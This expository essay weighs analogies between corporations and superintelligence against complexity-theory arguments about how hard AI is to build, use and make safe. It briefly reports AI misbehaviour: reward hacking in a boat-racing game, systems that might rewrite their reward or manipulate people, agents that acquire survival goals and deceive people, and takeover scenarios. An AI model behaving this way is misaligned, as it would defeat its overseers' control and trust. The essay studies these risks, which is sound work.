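# Informal Analogies and Formal Complexity Results in Arguments about AI Difficulty

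## What an analogy claims and what a hardness theorem claims

People have long debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) can match human thinking, how powerful it would be, and whether its makers could keep it safe. Direct evidence about machines that do not exist yet is scarce, so many arguments rely on something better understood. Some writers reason by analogy. For instance, they observe that a large corporation already applies more brainpower to its goals than any one person has, and they infer from corporations how a superintelligence (a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would behave. Others cite a proof that some problem is hard, drawing on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies mathematical problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them.

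An analogy gives a reason, strong or weak, to expect that one thing shares a feature of another. A hardness theorem is certain, but it applies only to a mathematically defined problem, not to "intelligence" or "safety" in the everyday sense. Anyone who applies such a theorem to AI therefore also needs a formalisation, which replaces the ordinary-language question with a mathematical problem, and a bridge premise, which is the claim that the formal result carries over to real AI systems. The theorem does not prove the bridge premise. Bridge premises are often analogies, so the two kinds of argument should be examined together.

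### Three meanings of "AI difficulty"

"AI is hard" can mean that human-level AI is hard to build. It can also mean that the problems an AI would face are so hard that even a very capable system would make little progress on them. Or it can mean that an AI is hard to make safe, or hard to prove safe, regardless of how hard it was to build.

The problems an AI faces can be hard even if building the AI or verifying its safety is not, and the reverse is also possible. Nobody knows an efficient method for perfect play in a suitably defined version of Go on boards of every size, yet engineers have built programs that beat the best humans on the ordinary board. An AI could also, without contradiction, be easy to build, good at its tasks and impossible to verify. A forum post titled *10 quick takes about AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth) makes a separate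 claim about each difficulty, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The post claims that complexity theory sets no practical bound on the problems an AI faces. It argues that the algorithms needed to build AGI can't be too complicated, because evolution found them and packed them into a small, low-power brain. It is pessimistic about safety, arguing that a habit of honesty and a rule against lying would not be enough, because a system might still break the rule in the rare case where the stakes are high and nobody can observe it.

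A writer can easily shift from the difficulty of one task to the difficulty of another without noticing. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that begins with computational chemistry. Naam notes that even the fastest and least accurate methods for modelling molecules take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. He then supposes, "by analogy", that designing intelligence also scales quadratically. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.41, or 70% of 2). Naam's evidence is about a task that an AI might face, but his conclusion is about building the next AI, so the chemistry supports the conclusion only to the extent that the two tasks scale alike.

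### The parts of an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in some known respects; the source has a further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true.

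The encyclopedia's example comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life. Applied to Mars, the argument looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

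The first four rows list the shared properties, which philosophers call the positive analogy. A full account would also list the known differences, such as the cold on Mars, which are called the negative analogy.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, introduced this two-column layout in 1966, along with a distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. Horizontal relations run across the table and are likenesses between the two cases, such as Earth and Mars both having a moon. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the properties of one case, as when one property causes another. The inference to life on Mars needs a vertical relation in which something in the upper rows helps produce life on Earth, and the same connection has to be possible on Mars. Reid's likenesses are all real, but Earth's moon also goes round the sun, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, and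 nothing lives there. Adding more rows of the same kind would not make the argument much better.

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable analogy in science. The source and target must share observable properties, the relations between properties within the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack a property essential to the source. For example, physicists once used fluid flow to develop a theory of how heat spreads. A fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy failed the third condition once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

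The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges these conditions too strict, partly because they would exclude mathematics, which has no causal relations. Its example is a geometer who knows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Here the vertical relation is logical. It is the proof about rectangles, and the guess is good to the extent that the steps of that proof have counterparts in three dimensions.

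In Hesse's terms, the horizontal relation in Naam's analogy is that modelling molecules and designing minds are both demanding technical work. The vertical relation in chemistry is a count of steps, which explains why particular methods slow down as molecules get larger. The gap in Naam's argument is that he offers no such count for designing minds, and it isn't obvious what one would count. Philosophers have no accepted rule for how much an analogy of this sort supports its conclusion.

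### What complexity theorists measure

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with a specified input and a required answer. For example, "Do two given whole numbers share a factor larger than 1?" is a problem, and the same question about 12 and 35 is an instance of it. Theorists rank problems rather than single instances because an instance has one fixed answer, so a program can solve it at once by printing that answer. They measure difficulty by how the work grows as the inputs get longer.

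Theorists usually measure that growth by the worst case, which is the input of a given length on which a method needs the most steps. Euclid's method for finding common factors does very well by this standard, needing at most about five divisions for each decimal digit of the input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. The crudest way to factor a number, by contrast, is to try every smaller number as a divisor. The work is proportional to the number itself, so each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. A number of about 400 digits fits on a sheet of paper, but there are numbers of that length that nobody could expect to factor with present equipment and methods.

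The standard classes build on this measure:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The common-factor question is in P.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. An example is satisfiability: can the variables in a logical formula take values, true or false, that make the whole formula true? Finding such values may take a long search, but anyone who has them can confirm that they work.
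- coNP contains the problems whose no-answers are quick to check. "Is this formula true whatever values its variables take?" belongs here, because one set of values that makes the formula false settles the matter.

Every problem in P is in NP and in coNP as well, since a fast method can simply work out the answer again.

A problem is NP-hard when a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that satisfiability has this property. It is also in NP, and theorists call problems with both properties NP-complete. These results are conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Erickson's textbook chapter *NP-Hardness* (2016) compares calling a problem NP-hard to announcing, "If I own a dog, then it can speak fluent English." The speaker hasn't strictly denied owning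 a dog, but everyone who hears this will conclude that there isn't one. Nearly all computer scientists similarly conclude that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time methods.

Undecidability is a stronger property and rests on no such conjecture. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single algorithm can do this correctly for all programs and inputs. Many programs are still easy to judge. For example, a program with no loops or recursion always stops.

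A lower bound is a proof that no method of a stated kind can use less than a certain amount of time, memory or communication. For example, any method that sorts a list of *n* items purely by comparing pairs needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. But as *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes, ordinary numbers can be sorted by using their digits directly, in time roughly proportional to *n*. The lower bound is still true, but it does not apply to this method because the method does more than compare pairs. Some lower bounds do hold for computation in general. For instance, some problems that a computer can solve in about *n*³ steps cannot be solved in *n*² steps. For satisfiability and thousands of other NP-complete problems, though, nobody has a proof that rules out every fast method.

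All the hardness results so far concern the worst case. An average-case result concerns instances drawn from a stated distribution, and the two can differ widely. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about *n*² steps on its worst inputs, while merge sort never needs more than about *n* log *n*. Quicksort is still usually faster in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise cites satisfiability as an NP-hard problem that known methods solve quickly on average, or on many of the instances that people care about. How often this happens with hard problems is a separate question.

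### One reduction in full

Theorists usually prove that a problem B is NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem A to it. The reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer.

The clearest example involves two problems about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A vertex cover is a group of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The independent-set problem is to decide whether a given graph has an independent set of at least *k* vertices, and the vertex-cover problem is to decide whether it has a vertex cover of at most some given size.

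Take a graph with *n* vertices, and split the vertices into a group S and the remainder R. S is an independent set exactly when no edge has both ends in S. This is true exactly when every edge has at least one end in R, which is the definition of R being a vertex cover. So a graph has an independent set of size *k* exactly when it has a vertex cover of size *n* − *k*. The reduction leaves the graph unchanged and replaces *k* with *n* − *k*.

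We can check the equivalence on a ring of five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. Vertices 1 and 3 share no edge, so they form an independent set of size 2. The remaining vertices, 2, 4 and 5, form a vertex cover of size 5 − 2 = 3, since vertex 2 touches edges 1–2 and 2–3, vertex 4 touches 3–4 and 4–5, and vertex 5 touches 5–1. No smaller cover exists, because each vertex touches two edges, so two vertices touch at most four of the five. By the equivalence, no independent set of size 3 exists either.

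This gives a hardness result only if one of the two problems is already known to be hard. Independent set is known to be hard because satisfiability reduces to it, by a reduction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The reduction starts with a formula made of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*". At least one alternative in every clause must be true. Satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas of this shape. The reduction draws a triangle for each clause, labels its corners with the three alternatives, and adds an edge between any two corners that contradict each other, such as *p* in one triangle and not-*p* in another. If the formula has *m* clauses, an independent set of size *m* must take exactly one corner from every triangle and can't take two that contradict each other. The chosen alternatives can therefore all be true together,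 and they satisfy every clause. Conversely, any values that satisfy the formula make at least one corner of each triangle true, and taking one true corner from each gives an independent set of size *m*. So a fast method for independent set would also give a fast method for satisfiability.

Anyone with a fast method for vertex cover could also answer any independent-set question quickly, by doing the subtraction, running the method and reporting its answer. Since no fast method for independent set exists unless P equals NP, none exists for vertex cover either.

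Erickson teaches that to prove problem A hard, one must reduce a known hard problem *to* A. People often get this backwards, but a reduction from A to a hard problem doesn't show that A is hard. For example, deciding whether a whole number is even can be reduced to satisfiability. The reduction produces the formula "*p* or not *p*" if the number's last digit is even, and "*p* and not *p*" otherwise. The first formula is satisfiable and the second isn't, so the reduction is valid, even though checking evenness is trivial. The independent-set example can hide this mistake, because subtraction happens to work in both directions.

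The mistake matters for arguments about AI because almost any task can be written as an instance of an NP-hard problem. Engineers translate planning tasks into satisfiability problems so that they can use good solvers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that such solvers can solve translated plans with millions of clauses and variables. Expressing an AI's job as an NP-hard problem gives one way to attempt the job, but it doesn't show that the job is hard. To prove that it is hard, someone would have to show that every instance of some known hard problem can be expressed as an instance of the job.

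Even a correct reduction carries over only what its construction preserves. The subtraction preserves exact answers but not good approximations, so a useful guarantee for vertex cover becomes worthless for independent set. A simple, fast method finds a vertex cover at most twice as large as the smallest one. On the five-vertex ring, the smallest cover has three vertices, so the guarantee would permit a cover of all five. That would leave an independent set of size zero, when the largest has size two.

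### Two questions that sound alike

In the eighteenth century, the residents of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of the town's seven bridges exactly once. With seven bridges, there are roughly 2⁷, or 128, walks to try. For a city like Venice, with 420 bridges, the same search would take longer than the age of the universe on the fastest imaginable computer, according to *Prologue*, the opening chapter of a textbook on computation.

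In 1736, Leonhard Euler found a way to tell, without searching through routes, whether a walk can cross every bridge exactly once. He in effect treated each piece of land as a vertex and each bridge as an edge. A walker who arrives at a vertex by one edge has to leave by another, so the edges at every vertex must pair off, except possibly at the start and finish. A connected graph therefore has a closed route that uses every edge once exactly when an even number of edges meets at every vertex. If exactly two vertices have an odd number, there is a route that uses every edge once from one of them to the other. In Königsberg all four vertices had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the map, so the problem is easy even for Venice.

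In 1859 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton put a different puzzle on sale. The player had to travel along the edges of a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces, and visit every corner exactly once. Hamilton's question is the Königsberg question with "vertex" in place of "edge". Yet Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a graph has a route through every vertex exactly once is NP-complete, which makes finding such a route NP-hard. Nobody knows a simple property, comparable to Euler's even numbers, that settles whether a route exists. The best general methods still amount to a search that grows exponentially. A proposed route is easy to check, but when no route exists there may be no short way to prove it. In the Königsberg case, Euler could prove it by pointing to three vertices with an odd number of edges.

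Hesse's distinction fits this case closely. The features of the two problems match almost completely, with the same graphs, the same walker and the same rule of "once each", but the logic within each problem differs. Euler's argument works because the walker must use every edge, which forces the edges at a vertex to pair off. A walker who must visit every vertex can ignore most of the edges, so the pairing argument does not apply.

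Small graphs show that either kind of route can exist without the other. If two triangles share a single corner, an even number of edges meets at every vertex, so a closed route can use every edge exactly once by tracing a figure of eight. But no closed route can visit every vertex exactly once, because it would have to pass through the shared corner twice. In a graph of four vertices with an edge between each pair, a round trip through all four is easy, but no route uses every edge exactly once because three edges, an odd number, meet at every vertex.

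Such pairs are common. A set of university lecture slides, *NP-hardness*, lists several, each matching an efficiently solvable problem with a probably intractable one. Finding the shortest path between two points is easy, but finding the longest path that never revisits a point is probably intractable. Satisfiability is easy when each clause offers two alternatives and NP-hard when each offers three. In map colouring, the larger number gives the easier problem. Four colours are always enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct, so that question is easy to answer, but telling whether three are enough is probably intractable.

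Hardness can also pass between problems that look nothing alike. A logical formula doesn't resemble a graph, but satisfiability reduces to independent set because someone found a translation and proved that it preserves every answer. Someone who argues that building, using or securing an AI is "like" the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of many cities) needs the same kind of translation, from the travelling-salesman problem to the AI problem. Until they provide one, their argument is an analogy, and the theorem that the travelling-salesman problem is hard doesn't make it stronger.

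## The view that corporations show what superhuman AI would be like

A company such as Boeing pursues goals and designs aircraft that no single engineer could design, so writers who want an existing example of superhuman intelligence often choose the corporation. They disagree about what the example shows. Ramez Naam uses it to argue that AI won't suddenly become far more capable, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang to argue that companies are what we should worry about, and the researcher Katja Grace to argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe is incomplete.

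### Three uses of the same likeness

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post first published in 2014, argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, each in less time than the last. Besides an argument from computational difficulty, the post makes one from history, that corporations already have far more intelligence than any human and already work on increasing it. Naam's favourite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software that helps to design the next ones. This loop helped to drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant, whereas in a hard takeoff it would have shrunk. Naam adds that the first AI smarter than a human would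 still be far less capable than all the people and computers behind it, and he expects it to get good job offers rather than take over the world.

Intel's constant doubling time is evidence about AI only if whatever kept it constant would also act on a self-improving AI. Intel's engineers did not get smarter as its chips got faster, which may be why the doubling time never shortened. An AI that could improve all of its own parts would escape that limit. But Intel's history is also consistent with each improvement being harder to find than the last, a problem that an AI would face too.

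In the BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought tech companies resembled this AI. Both pursue one goal whatever the side effects, and both lack what psychologists call insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations have that ability, but in Chiang's view capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. One of his examples is Uber, which found more drivers by persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He concluded that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was a more serious concern than superintelligence, which he thought technologists had imagined in their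 own image.

Evidence about corporations can settle whether they do harm by chasing a single measure, without any analogy to AI. But the analogy can't support the claim that fears of AI are misplaced, as Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that corporations and superintelligences would share a mechanism, since both optimise for something much narrower than what people value. Facebook's staff, for instance, know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. The shared mechanism is a reason to expect trouble from both. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declares that stars are the real fusion plants, and infers that nobody will ever build one.

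Several commenters replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point, which is a fair reading of most of the essay. Chiang also doubted that the threat from AI was real, but his direct reasons were unrelated to corporations. He argued that "superintelligence" is a poorly defined idea and that the methods behind the best Go program of 2017 were no use for physical tasks.

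Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction) replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI catastrophe. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Their goals, such as maximising revenue, differ from humanity's, and according to the standard argument even small differences of this kind lead to terrible futures when a powerful agent acts on them. Corporations are also more capable than individuals, so by the same reasoning they would gather resources until they controlled the future. Yet people who see real problems with corporations don't generally expect them to end humanity.

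Grace's argument requires a weaker analogy than Naam's. Corporations only have to satisfy the premises of the standard argument as its defenders state them, rather than resemble AI in general. If corporations satisfy those premises without bringing catastrophe, the premises don't establish the conclusion. A defender could say that corporations consist of humans, or aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace answers that the argument must then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Each difference could therefore be a missing premise, which the defender has to show is true of AI.

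### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a short survey by the research group AI Impacts, lists experiments that compare groups with individuals, and the groups mostly do better. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often, apparently in part because members caught one another's mistakes. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. These experiments used small groups and short tasks, so they are weak evidence about a firm with thousands of employees.

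Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI, argues that larger organisations are strongly superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Aircraft design is one such task, and Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. Choosing a move in a board game is much harder to divide. In 2010, before programs could beat the best Go players, a company the size of Microsoft couldn't have played far above the level of its strongest employee, so it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against a "World" team that chose its moves by vote.

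Adding people may help so little with such tasks because the best proposal improves slowly as the group grows. Suppose everyone in a company proposes a strategy and the company adopts the best one. If the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten proposals will average about 123, the best of a hundred about 138, and the best of a thousand about 149, so the last 900 people add only 11 points. This calculation overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the proposals are independent and that managers recognise the best one. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, for example, a professional commentator thought it was a mistake, and a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

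The introductory site AISafety.info makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. Corporations come closest to "collective superintelligence", which results from many minds working together, but they lack "quality superintelligence", which is thought of a higher order. For example, Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to.

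*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a forum post that defends a version of Naam's view, replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so it doesn't matter if an oil company composes bad music. The post also counts an organisation's computers as part of it, so the size of human skulls doesn't limit its thinking. These points are reasonable for music and data processing, but they don't show that corporations are superhuman at strategy, which is relevant to nearly every goal and is what a corporation would need most to take control of anything. Grace's premise that corporations are superhuman is therefore only partly true. Naam's example of chip design is a good one, because that work can be divided among thousands of people.

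A commenter on the AI Impacts survey proposes a stricter test, instrumental efficiency. An agent passes relative to an observer who can never find a better way to reach the agent's goal than the one it takes. A modern chess program passes relative to almost any human player. Corporations fail, since a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had noticed for years. But a second commenter replies that efficiency is always relative to someone, and that we can still learn from corporations how people try to restrain powerful agents in advance.

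### Speed and Amdahl's law

Arbital also lists speed among the differences: a corporation has no basic speed advantage over its members, "since speed does not parallelize". Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, makes this remark precise. Let *s* be the fraction of a job that workers must do in sequence, and let *n* workers share the remainder equally. If one worker takes 1 unit of time, *n* workers take *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*, so:

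speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. If 5% of the work is serial, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20. For example, if a job would take one person 100 days, 5 of them serial, twenty people would need 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 days, which is about 10 times faster. A thousand people would need about 5.1 days, or 19.6 times faster, and no number of people could finish in less than 5 days.

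The formula assumes a job of fixed size, equally fast workers, and a parallel part that divides perfectly without overhead. Real teams spend time on meetings and handovers, so they speed up less than it predicts. The fixed size can make the law look more restrictive than it is, because organisations often hire people to do more work, not to finish the same work sooner. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* similarly notes that many computing systems grow easily to process more data, but less easily to process the same data faster. The 5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of corporate strategy or AI research.

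Amdahl's law applies to AI as well, so a thousand copies of a program sharing the 100-day job would get a speed-up of less than 20. But an AI might think faster at every step, including the serial ones, which a corporation can't do. If every step took a hundredth of the time, the whole job would take a hundredth of the time, whatever *s* was.

However, some steps don't consist of thinking. Suppose the five serial days are spent making a test chip in a factory. The job would then take five days even if thinking were infinitely fast, so the limit of 20 applies again. Grace describes a possible future of this kind, in which science speeds up enormously only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine isn't one of those areas. Naam's conclusion is more plausible the more progress in AI depends on factories and slow experiments. Intel's record doesn't separate the time its engineers spent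 thinking from the time they spent waiting.

### Copying and self-modification

A company grows by hiring people, who need training, communicate in words and have goals of their own. Arbital contrasts this with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given more computing power, it could run more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, or become one larger mind whose parts exchange information much faster than people can talk. AI Impacts adds that humans, unlike computers, have no division between hardware and software. Physical barriers such as fences can confine a person but are less likely to stop a program from spreading.

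Copying an AI doesn't guarantee that the copies will cooperate perfectly. They share a goal if they all want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, but their goals conflict if each wants to hold power itself, even though their code is identical. So this difference between AI and corporations depends on the AI's goals as well as on how easily it can be copied.

Self-modification matters most for Naam's argument. A corporation can reorganise its departments, but its thinking happens in its employees' brains, and it can't rewrite the basic procedures they use. According to Arbital, corporations also show little interest in the improvements they could make. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a project will finish on time, and attempts at reform tend to produce bureaucracy. However, *Intelligence explosion in organizations,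 or why I'm not worried about the singularity* points out that a company can buy computers and pay for AI research.

This makes it more plausible that Intel's pace stayed steady because its engineers stayed the same, but it doesn't show that an AI would accelerate. Arbital's article asserts that a paperclip maximiser could get much stronger returns from working on its own algorithms, but doesn't estimate how large those returns would be or how quickly they would fall.

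### Human members and equal rivals

The remaining two differences are restraints on corporations. First, a corporation's members are human. Tobacco companies have treated the outside world as a psychopath might, but, as noted on Arbital, their staff would still object to being turned into paperclips. Second, employees' interests differ from the company's. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution, and someone who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would bear most of the legal risk while the company took most of the benefit.

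Human members limit how badly a corporation can behave, but it can still do a great deal of harm, as Chiang's point about insight suggests. A stronger reason for confidence, given by a contributor to the forum discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, is that corporations and states rely on humans and so have no incentive to get rid of them. An AI that could do everything itself would not have this reason to keep people alive.

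The second restraint is that every corporation faces others of similar strength, along with governments, trading partners and the public, all of whom think at the same speed. An AI might not have equals for long. Arbital's article describes a hypothetical leading project that is two months ahead of the next one. That is a short lead at human speed, but if the leading AI began to think and improve itself many times faster, the gap in ability could grow very large before the second project caught up.

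*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, uses this restraint as an argument against her. Governments are the most powerful human organisations, and they have been less restrained. They have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. Governments would not let a company keep nuclear weapons, so corporations may behave well partly because governments are stronger than they are. In the comments, the author imagines advising a planet where no organisation is larger than a family, and says it would be a mistake to tell its people about companies but not about states.

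So a defender of the standard argument can fill the gap Grace identifies in at least two ways. One is to add that the AI would have no equals, but this probably requires a fast takeoff, which Naam denies. Another is to add that AI systems would not need humans. This allows a slow takeoff and many competing AIs, because competition among systems that don't need people would not necessarily protect people. But it requires AI that can replace almost all human labour, and rivals with little reason to defend human interests.

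### From a likeness to an economic model

Economists mathematically model one reason corporations are hard to control as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ and whose knowledge or actions the principal can't fully observe. Shareholders and managers are a standard case. The results of such a model also hold for a person and an AI system that satisfy its assumptions, even if the AI resembles a company in no other way.

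*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's possible actions in each situation. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance and so align the two parties perfectly. Real contracts have gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday may not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps too. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

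Several causes of these gaps carry over well:

| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook harmful side effects |
| Drafting takes time and money | Engineering a fuller reward takes time and money |
| A court can't verify some terms | No known method can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

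The analogy is weaker for bargaining. A party to a contract may keep quiet about a risk to protect private information, but designers don't normally negotiate a reward function with the machine.

A deeper difference is that human agents have interests of their own, so a principal has to give them incentives. An AI's designer chooses its goal, so in principle the two have no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that a conflict appears whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it acts to score well on its own reward even if this harms the human, and "strongly strategic" if it might also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

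Even so, the theory's remedies may not work on a machine. One remedy is to sell the project to the agent. Suppose careful work returns 100 on average and takes 50 in effort, while careless work returns 50 and takes 20. Luck also affects the return, so the owner can't tell from it which kind of work the agent did. On a fixed wage the agent will be careless, since that saves 30 in effort. If the agent instead buys the project for a price *P* and keeps the returns, careful work leaves the agent with 50 − *P* and careless work with 30 − *P*, so careful work is better by 20 at any price. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, this requires an agent who is risk-neutral and has enough wealth. An AI system with no money can't buy the project, and one that doesn't value profit has no reason to care about keeping it.

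The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how far the theory applies. Christiano had described a future in which automated systems come to seek influence, until so many fail at once that humans can't recover. An automated corporation, for instance, might take its owners' money and run. Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agency failures. *And the AI would have got away with it too* replied by citing cases in which human agents betray their principals completely because they can escape punishment. On this view, Hanson's argument takes for granted the disputed claim that institutions or rivals will keep AI agents in check.

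In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether that literature could settle the matter. Economists measure the cost of an agency problem by "agency rents", roughly what the agent gains beyond the pay it would need to accept the job. Carlier and Davidson thought that AI agents could earn some rents, because their interests might diverge from ours and we would monitor them imperfectly. Intuitively, a principal who could see every lapse could write a contract that punished each one. A reader questioned whether imperfect monitoring produces rents unless the agent also has some other advantage, such as a lack of competitors.

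Carlier and Davidson concluded that the findings don't transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and they are brittle, so it isn't safe to apply their results to new situations. Rents are also too narrow a measure, because the principal-agent relationship is only one part of most stories about AI catastrophe. A manager who inflates his expenses collects a rent, but a model with binding contracts leaves out the possibility that a system takes the company away from its owners. So the literature doesn't confirm Christiano's fear, but it can't rule it out in the way Hanson suggested. A commenter on their post argued for extending the models, since rents might let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence.

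### Firms staffed by AI agents

The comparison changes if the corporation's employees are AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is about groups of AI agents built on large language models, but its argument bears on such firms. The paper argues that when a person delegates to an agent, or one agent delegates to another, one party knows things the other doesn't. It also cites evidence that agents acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and will deceive people or other agents to pursue them. If that evidence holds up, AI agents resemble human employees in having their own goals, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had treated as the main difference between the two. The evidence would not restore the other assumptions of principal-agent theory, such as a contract that the principal can enforce.

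*Foom & Doom 1* says that existing AIs were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. It predicts that future groups of human-level AIs would need no more help than groups of humans do. The table below compares an ordinary corporation with a firm that runs without people, leaving aside how soon such a firm could exist.

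| | Ordinary corporation | Firm staffed only by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Human speed | Possibly much faster for thought; factories and courts stay slow |
| Copying | Recruits and trains each person | Copies a trained agent as computing power allows |
| Self-modification | Can't alter its employees' brains | Can retrain or replace its agents, if it has access to them |
| Human members | Staff may refuse, leak or resign | No human staff, though owners and customers may remain human |
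| Internal conflict | Common | Possible, if agents have separate goals or hide information |
| Rivals | Firms and governments of similar speed | Similar rivals, if others have comparable agents |

Intel's history would be poor evidence about a firm like this, except where physical work limits the rate of progress. Grace's comparison would be much weaker, because the firm would lack the human staff who help restrain today's corporations, although it might still have rivals. Chiang's complaint would apply more strongly than it did in 2017, because he blamed capitalism for discouraging people in corporations from asking whether their course of action was a good idea, and this firm would have no human employees who could ask.

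## The view that computational complexity limits how capable AI can become

Naam based his case against a hard takeoff on both Intel's record and computer science. On many important problems, the work required grows much faster than the size of the problem, so an AI far more intelligent than a person might get only slightly further. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has made a similar argument about jobs, and the software engineer Keith Adams has made one about superintelligence.

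### The case for a limit

Naam's best evidence comes from computational chemistry. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which takes too much computation to be practical for molecules with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but these can be wrong and still take longer to compute as molecules get larger. Naam pointed out that the field was still hard in 2014, even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than when the field began in the 1950s. However, AI later succeeded at protein folding, one of his examples.

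In a follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam applied the pattern to designing minds. He thought a mind of intelligence 2 was probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the intelligence, or even exponentially, as it does for exact solutions to the travelling-salesman problem.

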